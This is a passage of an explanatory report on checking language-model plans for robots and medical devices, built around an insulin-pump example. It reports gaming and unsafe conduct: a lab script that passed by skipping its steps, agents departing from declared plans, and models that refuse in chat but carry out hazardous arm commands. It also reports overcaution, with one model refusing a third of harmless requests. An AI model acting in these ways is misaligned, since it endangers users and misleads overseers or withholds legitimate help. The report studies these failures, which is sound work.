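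Suppose the model proposes that Dana eat at noon and leave at 12:25, but lunch takes 40 minutes. Programs called critics check the plan. One might be VAL, which checks preconditions, while others check the timetable, the budget or a safety rule. The timetable critic reports that lunch and the ride overlap. A controller puts this and any other problems into a new prompt, and the model revises the plan. The loop ends when every critic that enforces a hard requirement accepts the plan, or when the system reaches its limit on attempts.

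Critics can reject a plan without explanation, name one error, list all of them, or suggest a repair. They are often easier to build than a planner for the same task, because checking a budget takes less work than searching for the best trip within it. The guarantee covers only what they check, though, and the loop can succeed only if the model eventually proposes a good plan.

With VAL as the critic, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, compared with about a third on a single attempt. In Logistics, a delivery domain, its success rate rose from at most 14% to 70%. In Blocksworld with disguised names, it reached only about 10%, because GPT-4 rarely produced a good plan even after VAL rejected the bad ones.

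Travel planning is closer to Dana's request, since it combines firm limits with common sense. Kambhampati and colleagues used a benchmark on which the best existing methods with GPT-3.5-Turbo satisfied all the requirements only 0.7% of the time. They turned the requirements into critics that checked, for example, the user's budget and the variety of attractions. Allowing up to ten rounds of revision raised the success rate about sixfold, to about 4%, so most requests would still end without an acceptable itinerary. The system can at least detect these failures and tell the traveller that it found no plan.

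Feedback from a validator can also help during training. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Does AI Make Fewer Mistakes in Planning?* describes a 2025 study by Pulkit Verma and colleagues, who trained Llama-3 to write down the state after every action and then correct the errors a validator found. The trained model produced valid plans for 94% of Blocksworld problems, 79% of Logistics problems and 64% of disguised Blocksworld problems. Feedback that named the violated condition helped more than a plain pass or fail. This training makes the model less dependent on later revision, but all three tests are textbook puzzles with complete rules.

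### Using a planner only for the parts it can solve

Household robots rarely have all the information that formal planning requires. A robot might know that it must open a fridge before taking something out, but not where the milk is. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) presents SCLPlan, which uses formal planning wherever the robot knows enough and a language model elsewhere.

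An engineer writes the robot's actions in PDDL, and the language model turns the request into a PDDL goal. Before each step, a classical planner tries to find a complete plan for reaching the goal, based on what the robot knows. If it succeeds, the robot follows that plan. Otherwise the language model chooses one action, and a program checks that action's preconditions. If one isn't met, the program tries to add the missing step, such as opening the fridge.

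Byrd and colleagues measured the two additions separately. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Tasks | Model alone | With precondition checks | With checks and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (134), GPT-4o-mini | 35.1% | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| ALFWorld (134), GPT-4o | 61.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Harder household tasks (16), GPT-4o-mini | 6.2% | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Harder household tasks (16), GPT-4o | 31.2% | 75.0% | 93.8% |
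| Physical four-legged robot (10) | 50% | 70% | 100% |

Precondition checks account for most of the improvement in the simulated tests. In the ALFWorld runs with these checks, about 23% of the actions GPT-4o proposed were invalid at first, and the program repaired 70% of them.

The full planner contributed more when the PDDL file described more of the task. In ALFWorld, which has ready-made actions such as "heat" and "clean", the planner supplied about 80% of the actions. The harder tasks left those actions out, so the robot had to work out, for example, that it could heat bread with a toaster. On these tasks, the planner supplied between 2% and 6% of the actions. GPT-4o-mini scored 10 tasks with the planner and 11 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

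On the physical robot, the planner alone completed three of the ten tasks. It failed a task in which a person agreed to hand over a bag only after the robot brought a drink. No engineer could have written that exchange into a domain file in advance, but the language model could respond to it.

The gain on ALFWorld is probably smaller now. Newer models choosing one action at a time averaged 88.8 out of 100 in the test by Zhu and colleagues, which leaves much less room for improvement than GPT-4o's 61.9%.

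### Running the program in a simulator

Preconditions can require a gripper to be empty before it picks up a pot, but they can't show whether the fingers will close on the handle or miss it. A system needs a physical trial or a simulation to determine that.

In *ASPIRE*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent access to a simulated robot. The agent writes a program and runs it from several starting positions. It then reads a trace of every call to the robot's functions, with its inputs, its result and the camera images before and after. It uses this to find the step that failed, changes the program and runs it again. Finally, the researchers test the program on starting positions that the agent did not practise on.

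In one case, the robot had to pick up a radio from a table. It found the radio but never reached it. The trace showed that the vision functions had worked but the navigation function had repeatedly returned a planning error. The program was sending the robot to a point within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside the safety margin. The agent rewrote the program to try approaches from several angles, and the robot picked up the radio. If the agent had been told only that the task failed, it might have changed the grasp or the vision instead.

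Lu and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure what each one added. On tabletop tasks with moved objects or altered instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 14% of the time without the engine that runs programs and records traces, and 62% with it. Adding evolutionary search, in which the agent writes several different programs at once and develops new ones from the best, raised this to 72%.

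Practice on the same kind of disturbance contributed to these scores. According to *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), the agent could run up to 75 trials for each task and disturbance before the final test, not counting evolutionary search. Opus 4.6 succeeded 31% of the time on unfamiliar longer tasks, with no practice and only notes from earlier repairs. The previous coding agent succeeded 4% of the time.

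Stronger models make better use of the traces. With Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, the same loop reached 96–99% on the three main groups of tasks. Evolutionary search then added at most two points to a group's average, compared with as many as 34 for Opus 4.6. The 14% baseline comes from Opus 4.6, so we can't use it to tell how much the traces themselves add for newer models.

Simulators work well here because failed attempts are harmless and resetting the scene is easy. On a physical robot, GPT-6 Astra failed to solve a Rubik's Cube in its first session, which lasted about 51 minutes, then solved it in the next two, which took 39 and 77 minutes. A person scrambled the cube and reset the scene between sessions. An agent could not practise insulin doses on Dana this way. It would need a simulator of her body, and the practice would be useful only to the extent that the simulator predicted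 her responses accurately.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent that keeps revising a plan until it passes in a simulator can end up with one that passes without doing the actual task. For example, one script for a liquid-handling robot, which moves measured amounts of fluid between containers, passed by skipping the steps it was supposed to perform.

*PRISM* (2026) describes a system that turns experimental procedures written in English into robot instructions. Its software checks that each robot exists, can perform the requested action and has the right arguments. The system then tests the protocol in a virtual environment. Passing these checks and the test is evidence that the robots can run the protocol, but a protocol can pass without being the experiment the scientist asked for.

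Error messages can even lead a model to make the wrong repair. *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation* (2023) lists the errors that scripts for Opentrons laboratory robots can produce, including one that occurs when the program is correct but the protocol is infeasible. A model could clear that error by finding a feasible way to do the step or by deleting the step. Both repairs pass if the only test is whether the script runs without errors. A check that the required amount of liquid ends up in the right well would reject the script with the deleted step.

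The test can also reject a correct program. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed runs by OpenRUA, a robot programming system. In about a quarter of those runs, the instruction left out a success condition or the test contradicted the instruction. Some of those programs may have done what the instruction asked.

Even an accurate test of success gives little information about how the robot completed the task. In one of the ASPIRE tasks, the robot had to push a plate to a stove with a bowl and a box in the way. The program that Opus 5.5 wrote succeeded 84% of the time by shoving both obstacles aside first. That does no harm in a simulator, but in a real kitchen the bowl might be full of hot soup.

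### Agents that misuse their tools

An agent with the right tool may still use it at the wrong time. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, connected OpenAI's o3 to a mobile robot with an arm. The model could request a description of the scene, check for unexpected events and call skills such as picking up or placing an object. Its instructions specified when to check for events and included examples, but the model checked irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession. Repeated changes to the instructions did not fix this.

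The model also sometimes placed objects without checking for free space. In one long task, it put down a box based on an outdated view of the table, but the box landed safely because there was still plenty of room. In another run, the model was asked to pick a tool for driving screws and chose a screwdriver over a power drill, although its prompt said the screwdriver was harder to grasp. The planned movement would have driven the arm into the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop.

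These demonstrations did not measure how often such errors occur, but they point to a problem with the design. The model could receive information about events only between actions. In a simulation of a farm robot, the battery could run low just after a long drive began, and the robot would keep moving away from its charger until the drive ended. A monitor outside the model could interrupt the drive if the driving skill accepts interruptions.

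### Agents that depart from their own plans

Solvers and validators check a written plan, which is useful only if the agent then follows it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models that wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time with the plan in view. A run counted as faithful if the agent carried out, in the stated order, every step that the researchers' program could score. The agent could take other actions in between.

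In household, programming and some web tasks, the models followed the plan in 12–45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

Some of these departures were probably sensible. An agent that finds the cup on the table, for example, has no reason to search the cupboard. The measurement is also rough, since agreement was only modest between the scoring program and human judges, and among the judges themselves. But a safety check of the written plan does not cover any of these departures, whether or not they are sensible.

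Oota and colleagues then used ordinary programs to enforce the plan's structure. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4 completed ALFWorld tasks under each arrangement.

| How the agent used its plan | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Plan in view, agent free to depart from it | 48.0% |
| Program runs a fixed plan | 55.6% |
| Program runs one step, then lets the model revise the rest | 63.3% |
| Program assigns subgoals to separate workers | 84.0% |
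| Program tries several plans and keeps the best run | 91.8% |

The rise from 48% to 92% overstates the value of following a plan, because the method that reached 92% gets several attempts. That method also can't be used for most physical tasks, since trying three plans for Dana's lunch would mean delivering insulin three times. Following one fixed plan exactly raised success by about eight points, and letting the model revise the remaining steps added about eight more.

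For a device such as Dana's pump, enforcement is useful even when it doesn't improve the success rate. If a program sends the approved steps, the pump receives the plan that passed the check at 11:30. If the model can still change the plan at 11:55, the harness needs to check the new command before it reaches the pump.

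## Is a plan that can be executed also safe?

Running an approved plan exactly as written protects Dana only if the plan is safe. The café plan would have met all her goals and still let her glucose fall too low. Recent tests show that language models often write plans with this kind of flaw, and that a model can get much better at reaching goals while improving little at detecting danger.

### Dangers the model has to infer

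In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) used DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks, to test whether executable plans are also safe. In one example, someone tells a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. The robot could leave the knife on the table, where the child can reach it, or put it in a drawer and close it. Both plans reach the goal. Because the request is harmless, a filter that reads only requests would allow either plan.

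The benchmark treats danger as an effect that an action has only under certain conditions. In simplified PDDL, the knife example might look like this:

```
(:action place_on
  :parameters   (?item ?surface)
  :precondition (holding ?item)
  :effect       (and (on ?item ?surface)
                     (not (holding ?item))
                     (when (and (sharp ?item) (child_near ?surface))
                           (increase (danger) 1))))
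```

The model receives this description without the `when` clause. It can see that a child is near the table, but it has to work out for itself why that matters. A validator that does have the clause then steps through the plan and keeps a danger count $d$, which starts at zero:

$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1} + \delta & \text{if action } i \text{ meets its danger condition} \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

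Here $\delta$ is the amount of danger the action adds. A plan passes if it reaches the goal with $d$ still at zero. The rules are fixed, so the same plan always gets the same result, which isn't guaranteed when another language model judges the plan.

The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 drafted the tasks from household planning benchmarks, a database of social norms and US hospital injury records. Automatic checks rejected 46% of the 33,728 drafts, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the rest. The dangers include cuts, burns and chemicals, as well as breaches of privacy and manners, such as making a delivery during a church service.

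Zhang and colleagues report three main rates for each of 23 models:

- F is the share of tasks for which the plan reaches the goal.
- S is the share for which it reaches the goal without triggering any danger.
- SI, or "safety intention", is the share for which the plan avoids danger, whether or not it could run. To calculate it, the validator changes the state whenever a precondition isn't met, so that the plan can continue, and skips any action that doesn't exist.

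The table shows seven of the models. The last column is the difference between F and S.

| Model | Reaches the goal (F) | Avoids danger (SI) | Reaches the goal safely (S) | Reaches the goal dangerously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 21.6% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 51.4% | 46.4% | 19.0% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.3% | 43.0% |
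| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% | about 71% | about 28% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 18.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner, failing to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Both rates come from 1,044 tasks that had proved difficult for a panel of seven models, so the second rate probably overstates how often it would write dangerous plans across the whole benchmark.

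Among 18 open-weight models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, planning ability (F) rose much faster with size than avoidance of danger (SI). A tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in F but only 4.5 in SI.

SI may overstate how careful the weakest models are, because a bad plan can avoid danger by accident. Llama-3.2-3B almost never reached the goal, yet it avoided danger in 41% of tasks. A plan consisting mostly of actions that don't exist has few chances to hurt anyone. The true gain from size could therefore be larger than 4.5 points. However, people who inspected 50 plans agreed with the score every time on whether the model had tried to avoid the danger.

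Long plans mainly made the goal harder to reach. Danger was harder to avoid when the safe plan needed extra steps, such as checking how salty a dish is before adding more salt. Social dangers were also harder to avoid than physical ones. GPT-5 safely completed 86.9% of tasks with physical dangers but only 63.5% of those with social ones.

### What happens when more plans work

Zhang and colleagues found that the rate of safe, goal-reaching plans is close to the product of the other two rates:

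$$S \approx F \times SI$$

One would expect this if a plan's chance of reaching the goal had nothing to do with its chance of avoiding danger. Across the 23 models, the product accounts for 99% of the variation in S.

Much of that close fit is automatic, though, because S and SI are almost equal when nearly every plan reaches the goal, and both S and the product are near zero when almost none do. Thirteen of the 23 models are at one of these extremes. For the other ten, the product is three to eight percentage points higher than S. For Llama-3.1-405B, for example, the product is 27.3% and S is 21.6%.

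Even as an approximation, the formula has a worrying consequence. Suppose a model avoids danger 52% of the time, and some improvement raises its goal-reaching rate from 52% to 99% without affecting its caution:

| | F = 0.52 | F = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and goal-reaching, F × SI | 27% | 51% |
| Dangerous and goal-reaching, F × (1 − SI) | 25% | 48% |
| Does not reach the goal | 48% | 1% |

After the improvement, safe plans nearly double, and so do dangerous plans that the robot can carry out. Many dangerous plans previously did no harm because the robot could not carry them out.

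A solver or validator could have this effect if it knows the preconditions but not the dangers. This is an inference from the formula, since Zhang and colleagues tested the models without outside verifiers and did not measure the effect of tools. The closest comparison in their data is DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised F from 51% to 99%. Safe plans rose from 19% to 56%, and dangerous plans that reached the goal rose from 32% to 43%. Dangerous plans increased less than in the worked example, partly because SI also rose by about ten points.

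A long list of permitted actions might also make plans less safe, even if they can still be executed. When Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks, SI fell by an average of 10.9 points across seven models. GPT-5-mini's rate of safe plans fell by 22.9 points, although it still reached the goal almost every time.

### Successful movements that break safety rules

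A safe plan can also become dangerous through the movements that carry it out. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied safety at the level of movement. They tested vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements without a written plan.

The researchers recorded simulated runs and checked them against rules in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. For example, contact forces had to stay below 200 newtons, objects not part of the task could move no more than 5 mm, and the robot could not tilt an object more than 15 degrees while carrying it. Each rule applied only where it made sense, so the robot could tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

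Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop runs, but each of them broke a rule in 18–28% of runs. In a simulated kitchen, 38–56% of the successful runs broke a rule, depending on the policy.

Five kitchen policies that started from the same positions succeeded in 43.1% to 81.9% of runs, while the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The most successful policy therefore succeeded unsafely in 37.7% of its runs, compared with 20.0% for the least successful.

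These figures depend heavily on where the limits are set. Nudging a salt shaker by 6 mm would count as a violation, although it harms nobody. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, so the task may be impossible without contact that the rules forbid. Still, a small test on a physical arm found the same kind of problem. Four of its 26 successful runs were unsafe.

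Another benchmark, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), found a closer link between skill and safety. The best policy's successes were unsafe 12.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the weakest policy's. But the best policy succeeded only 48% of the time, so the comparison covers a lower range of ability. Fan and colleagues also found a weak tendency for more successful policies to be safer within a given set of tasks. Skill and safety can improve together, but success rate is a poor measure of safety.

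Fan and colleagues also showed that training can target safety directly. They built 607 pairs of successful runs, each pairing a safe run with an unsafe one from the same starting position, and trained a policy to prefer the safe run. On one set of tabletop tasks, the average share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

### Harmless requests in hazardous scenes

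The newest general-purpose models can both plan a task and control the robot arm that carries it out. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, connected such models to a simulated arm through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In some tasks, the user made an innocent request that was dangerous only because of something in the scene. In one, the user asked the robot to wipe an object that turned out to be a power strip, and the only cloth was visibly wet.

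GPT-6 Astra caused an unsafe outcome in 12 of these 17 tasks (71%) at low reasoning effort, 13 (76%) at medium and 16 (94%) at high. With so few tasks, the differences are uncertain. The model never refused or asked for confirmation at any setting. In the runs without an unsafe outcome, it tried to do the task and failed, so the increase probably reflects better control of the arm rather than less caution.

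*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) stopped testing GPT-6 Astra on real robots after the model repeatedly issued unsafe commands. Some of these commands damaged hardware, but nobody was injured. The paper judged that the model understood the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

### Refusing in text, then acting

Some requests have no safe plan, and the right response is to refuse. Son, Kim and colleagues (*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, 2025) distinguish these from requests that are safe if the robot takes precautions. For example, a robot should refuse to heat a cat in a microwave, but if asked to heat a chicken wrapped in foil, it should remove the foil before heating the chicken. The 13 models they tested often rejected the plainly harmful requests but had trouble with those that required precautions.

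Early robot agents rarely refused hazardous tasks. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine agent designs in a simulated home on 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous. With GPT-4 as the model, the most cautious design rejected 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions, and six designs rejected none. One of those six, CoELA, reached the harmful goal only 16% of the time, mainly because it could seldom carry out its plans.

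Current models refuse many harmful requests in conversation, but they refuse much less often when controlling a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven recent models five hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. They kept the models and tasks the same and changed what the models had to produce. The table shows how often the models refused in text and in simulation.

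| What the model had to produce | Refused |
|---|---|
| Written instructions for a person | 73% |
| A written plan for a robot under its control | 84% |
| A program that moves the robot | 25% |
| Gripper positions, from camera images | 19% |
| Gripper positions, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Joint angles, from camera images | 19% |

The model refused most often when asked for a written robot plan, so telling it that it controls a robot did not make it less cautious. Refusals dropped when it had to write code or commands. Failure to recognise the objects can't fully explain the drop, because naming them did not change the overall refusal rate.

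On a physical robot, the models refused 18% of 612 trials when they controlled the gripper position and 41% of 252 trials when they controlled the joints, so refusal did not fall steadily as the commands became more detailed. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none of its trials on the physical robot.

In some failures, the model mistook an object for something else. In others, it identified the object but did not think through the consequences. Models went along with the burner task in 174 physical trials and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in the transcripts, although the same models mentioned these dangers when asked in text. There were only five tasks, each with one wording, so the exact percentages could change considerably on other tasks, but every model refused less often when it controlled the robot.

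In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) found a similar gap in a smaller study of GPT-6 Astra on an inexpensive physical robot arm. The three tasks included putting a knife in a toy basket and putting chocolate on a cat's food platter. In 15 trials the model never refused, and it completed the harmful action in four. The other 11 failed because the model could not handle the objects well enough. When Grover showed the model the starting images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it said no all 15 times, but it agreed to all 15 harmless versions.

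The control software may explain part of this difference. It instructed the model to work towards the user's goal and let it give up only if the goal could not be achieved. In three of the 464 calls made during the trials, the model mentioned possible harm, but each time it went straight back to the task. Grover did not test a different control prompt, so the study can't show how much the wording contributed. Asking the model directly also prompts it to think about safety.

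These models were responding to plain requests. People can also manipulate a model into harmful robot actions, and many of the attempts that Li and colleagues review succeeded.

### Which models are safer

The differences between models are large. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a robot in a simulated hospital room, such as to give a patient medication labelled for someone else. The models chose from 11 robot skills, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated medical ethics. No robot carried out the actions.

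On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases, but individual rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Newer models were safer, and so were larger open-weight models. Additional training on medical text made no consistent difference.

The benefit of size seems to conflict with the results of DESPITE, where larger models were only slightly better at avoiding danger. This may be because most of the hospital instructions were openly harmful, whereas DESPITE tests whether a model notices a hazard in an ordinary task. The hospital instructions that sounded most routine, such as changing the settings on a medical device, were among those models followed most often. Some of these may not be harmful, since increasing a patient's oxygen could be appropriate if a doctor had ordered it.

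Refusing more often is not always an improvement. Claude models had the lowest average violation rate, at 13.5%, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of the harmless instructions. A medical assistant that refused a third of Dana's ordinary requests could leave her without insulin when she needs it.

Some reasoning models plan more safely than models run without reasoning. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort avoided danger in 81% of the DESPITE tasks, and two Gemini reasoning models did so in 72% and 74%, compared with 50–55% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran without reasoning. But reasoning does not always make plans safer. Open-weight reasoning models stayed below 57%, and two Qwen3 models produced fewer safe plans with reasoning than without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods matter, but the published descriptions are too vague to identify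 which methods.

### Telling the model what to avoid

Stating the safety rules can help planners considerably. *SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 25 simulated household tasks with rules such as turning off a tap within a few steps. When the instructions included the rules, o4-mini completed 28% of the tasks without breaking any, compared with 1.3% when it had to infer them. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 0% to 24%. Part of the gain may have come from clearer instructions, because GPT-5-mini also completed more of the ordinary steps.

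In *VESTABENCH*, Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader (2025) did the opposite, removing safety guidelines from the prompt. The share of tasks that GPT-4.1-mini completed safely fell from 60% to 28% on a set of 50 household tasks, but only from 30% to 25% on a harder set of 100. When a stronger model criticised the first attempt and the planner tried again, removing the guidelines lowered the safe completion rate on the 50 tasks only from 74% to 70%.

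General reminders to behave responsibly helped much less than specific rules. Nakao and Takemoto added one to the prompts of the 17 models with the highest violation rates, and their average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one small medical model refused 96% of harmless instructions, up from 7%. This suggests that a specific rule, such as Dana's minimum glucose level, would help her assistant more than an instruction to be careful. But even with specific rules in the prompt, the best model in *SPOC* failed to complete 72% of the tasks safely.

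## How can a plan be checked before anything moves?

A safety rule in a prompt can influence what a model writes, but it can't stop a bad plan from reaching a device such as a pump. A separate program has to test the plan and block it if it fails. *Guardian Angels in the Wild* bases its whole design on such a test.

### Testing the whole plan first

The model first writes a complete plan in JSON, with the steps for every device. A simulator and validator then test whether the plan is safe and feasible. If it fails, the model can repair it a limited number of times. If every repair fails, the system uses its *fail-safe*, a fixed behaviour such as handing the decision to a person.

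In Dana's case, the café plan might look like this:

```
[
  {"time": "11:55", "call": "deliver_bolus", "units": 5},
  {"time": "12:00", "call": "book_ride", "to": "cafe"},
  {"time": "12:45", "event": "lunch", "carbs_g": 60},
  {"time": "13:00", "event": "dentist"}
]
```

The simulator runs these steps on a model of Dana's body and predicts that her glucose will fall to 64 mg/dL at 12:40, below her floor of 70. The harness sends this result back to the language model, which moves the dose to 12:40. The simulator then runs the entire plan again, because a repair to one step can break another. If the language model had moved lunch back to noon instead, Dana might have missed her car.

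The benchmark has 200 scenarios in four domains: driverless cars, automated insulin delivery, homes with several devices, and meeting management. Each scenario specifies which tasks depend on each other, which matter most, the user's personal requirements, and which events should trigger a new plan. The simulators are deterministic, like the validator in DESPITE.

Leading models did well on the easy and medium scenarios but much worse on the hard ones that involved several devices. This may be because the number of links between steps grows quickly with the number of devices, so each repair to the plan is more likely to cause a new problem. With a check in front of every device, a weak planner should cause more escalations rather than more injuries, provided the simulator includes the relevant danger.

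*LLMs as Guardian Angels* (Dingwani, 2025) describes an earlier student project on the same problem. The project used a language model to assess plans and reduce human oversight. The 2026 benchmark uses simulators instead, partly because language-model judges overrated plans in its hard scenarios.

### Five kinds of check

The table lists the main checks, roughly from the cheapest to the strongest.

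| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range | One call and a schema | Acceptance, or the faulty value | Order, timing and the current situation |
| Validator | The plan, the initial state, and each action's preconditions and effects | Acceptance, or the first step that cannot run | Conditions and effects that nobody wrote down |
| Simulation | The plan, a starting state, and a model of the device and its surroundings | A predicted course of events | Physics the model leaves out, and situations nobody tried |
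| Temporal logic with a model checker | A rule about time, and a model of every way the plan could unfold | Proof that the rule holds, or a run that breaks it | Missing rules, and behaviour outside the model |
| Constraint solving | Conditions on unknown quantities | Values that would break a rule, or proof that none exist | Anything the conditions leave out |

Several checks can produce a single verdict. *SLoSa* (2026), which trains small planning models, gives each plan one of five verdicts: a program cannot parse it, it violates a precondition, it breaks a safety rule, it misses the goal, or it succeeds.

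**Format and range checks** take almost no time and work well for limits that never change. Li and colleagues cite a test of DroneServer, a program that sits between a model and a drone and accepts only validated commands, so its limits apply even when the model misses a problem. In 110 simulated trials designed to make the drone leave its permitted zone, the model declined 48 commands, the server blocked the other 62, and no drone left the zone.

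A plan or program can look correct and still behave badly when run. In one evaluation of programs for factory controllers, competing methods scored within ten points of each other on a test of program structure. When the researchers ran the programs and compared their behaviour with a reference, the best method scored 52.2 and the others scored between 22.4 and 31.4.

A validator can test a complete plan or each action just before it runs. *SAGE* (2026) checks each action with a program that contains no language model. Across four models and 38 tasks, the program blocked 206 actions with unmet preconditions, such as placing an object in a closed container. The share of successful steps rose by 10.7 percentage points for the simplest planner. The gains were smaller for planners that already reasoned in a more structured way, and could have been due to chance. The blocked actions were invalid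 but not necessarily dangerous, since an arm that pushes a cup against a cupboard door may do no harm.

**A simulator** also predicts changes that no action causes, such as the fall in Dana's glucose while she sits in the car. Li and colleagues describe a system that ran generated programs for industrial robot arms in the manufacturer's simulator. This exposed errors that earlier checks had missed, including targets the arm could not reach and a suction gripper that let go at the wrong height. But each run covers only one course of events, so checking what happens if lunch arrives 20 minutes late requires another run. The results also depend on how well the simulator matches the real thing, so engineers sometimes build a *digital twin*, a simulator of one particular machine or person. It might model a single Mars rover or one patient's glucose.

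The plan that reaches the machine must also be the one that passed the check. Li and colleagues cite a control system for physics experiments that uses authorisation tokens to ensure this. The system issues a token only after a script has stayed within each device's limits in a simulator or an operator has approved it. The token is tied to the exact contents of the call, so the hardware will not run the call if the model changes it afterwards.

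### Rules about what happens along the way

A goal describes where a plan should end, but many safety rules concern what happens before then. In an example from *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a robot has to take a book to a sofa. It could achieve that goal and still pass through a forbidden area on the way.

Temporal logic can express such rules. Its most common form, linear temporal logic or LTL, adds four operators to ordinary logic:

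- **G** (globally): the condition holds now and at every later step.
- **F** (finally): the condition holds at some point.
- **X** (next): the condition holds at the next step.
- **U** (until): one condition holds until another becomes true.

Suppose the café uses a wheeled robot to bring Dana's pasta to her table, and the robot must stay below 0.5 m/s whenever a person is near. With $v$ for its speed, the rule is:

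$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{near} \rightarrow v < 0.5)$$

The arrow means "if … then". A checker can test the rule at each step of a short plan:

| Step | Speed (m/s) | Person near? | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the kitchen | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Cross the empty hall | 1.2 | No | Yes |
| Pass the queue | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Approach Dana's table | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Stop | 0.0 | Yes | Yes |

The robot can cross the hall at any speed because nobody is near. It goes past the queue too fast, and since **G** requires the rule to hold at every step, the whole plan fails. If the robot slowed to 0.4 m/s beside the queue, the plan would pass the check. But the check covers only the five moments in the table, so it would miss a robot that reaches the queue at 1.2 m/s, takes a second to slow down, and breaks the rule between two of those moments.

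The table is also based on the assumption that the hall stays empty. A *model checker* can test the plan without that assumption. It takes a description of the possible states of the robot and its surroundings, and the possible moves between them, and searches for any run that breaks the rule. If the description allows a customer to stand up at any moment, the model checker will find a run in which someone steps into the hall while the robot is crossing at 1.2 m/s. This run, called a counterexample, shows that the plan needs another condition, such as slowing down whenever a sensor detects a person.

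Model checking can also help train planners. Li and colleagues cite a method that uses it to check generated robot programs and trains GPT-4o-mini on those that pass. On unfamiliar kinds of task, this training raised the probability of generating a rule-following program by an average of 30 percent.

### Measuring the margin

A pass or fail does not show how close a plan came to breaking a rule. For measured quantities, a checker can calculate this margin, which is called *robustness*. For the rule "always $x$ above $c$", robustness is the smallest gap between the quantity and its limit at any time:

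$$\rho = \min_t \,\big(x(t) - c\big)$$

The value is positive if the plan keeps the rule and negative if the plan breaks it. The table compares the original café plan with two possible repairs, using five invented glucose predictions for each and Dana's floor of 70 mg/dL.

| Plan | Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Gap above 70 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five units at 11:55 | 140, 115, 88, 64, 95 | 70, 45, 18, −6, 25 | −6 |
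| Four units at 11:55 | 140, 118, 94, 76, 98 | 70, 48, 24, 6, 28 | 6 |
| Five units at 12:40 | 140, 132, 124, 116, 150 | 70, 62, 54, 46, 80 | 46 |

Both repairs pass, but the first has a much smaller margin. If the simulator's predictions can be off by as much as 10 mg/dL, Dana's true glucose could fall to 66 with the smaller dose. The later dose keeps all five values above 70 even with an error that large. A system can therefore use robustness to help choose between plans that both pass.

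For an upper limit, robustness is the limit minus the value. The robot's speed near a person peaked at 0.3 m/s above the limit, so its plan has a robustness of −0.3.

Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so it does not measure how long a violation lasts. A glucose level of 69 gives a robustness of −1 whether it lasts one minute or three hours. A doctor would treat those cases differently, so Dana's assistant would need a second rule about duration.

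### Searching for a value that breaks the plan

A simulator can predict what happens if Dana's lunch arrives at 12:45, while a constraint solver can determine whether any arrival time in a given range would cause a problem.

Suppose Dana must eat within 20 minutes of her dose. The plan delivers the dose at 11:55, and lunch could arrive at any time from noon to 12:45. Let $m$ be the number of minutes after noon when it arrives. The checker asks the solver for a value that meets both of these conditions:

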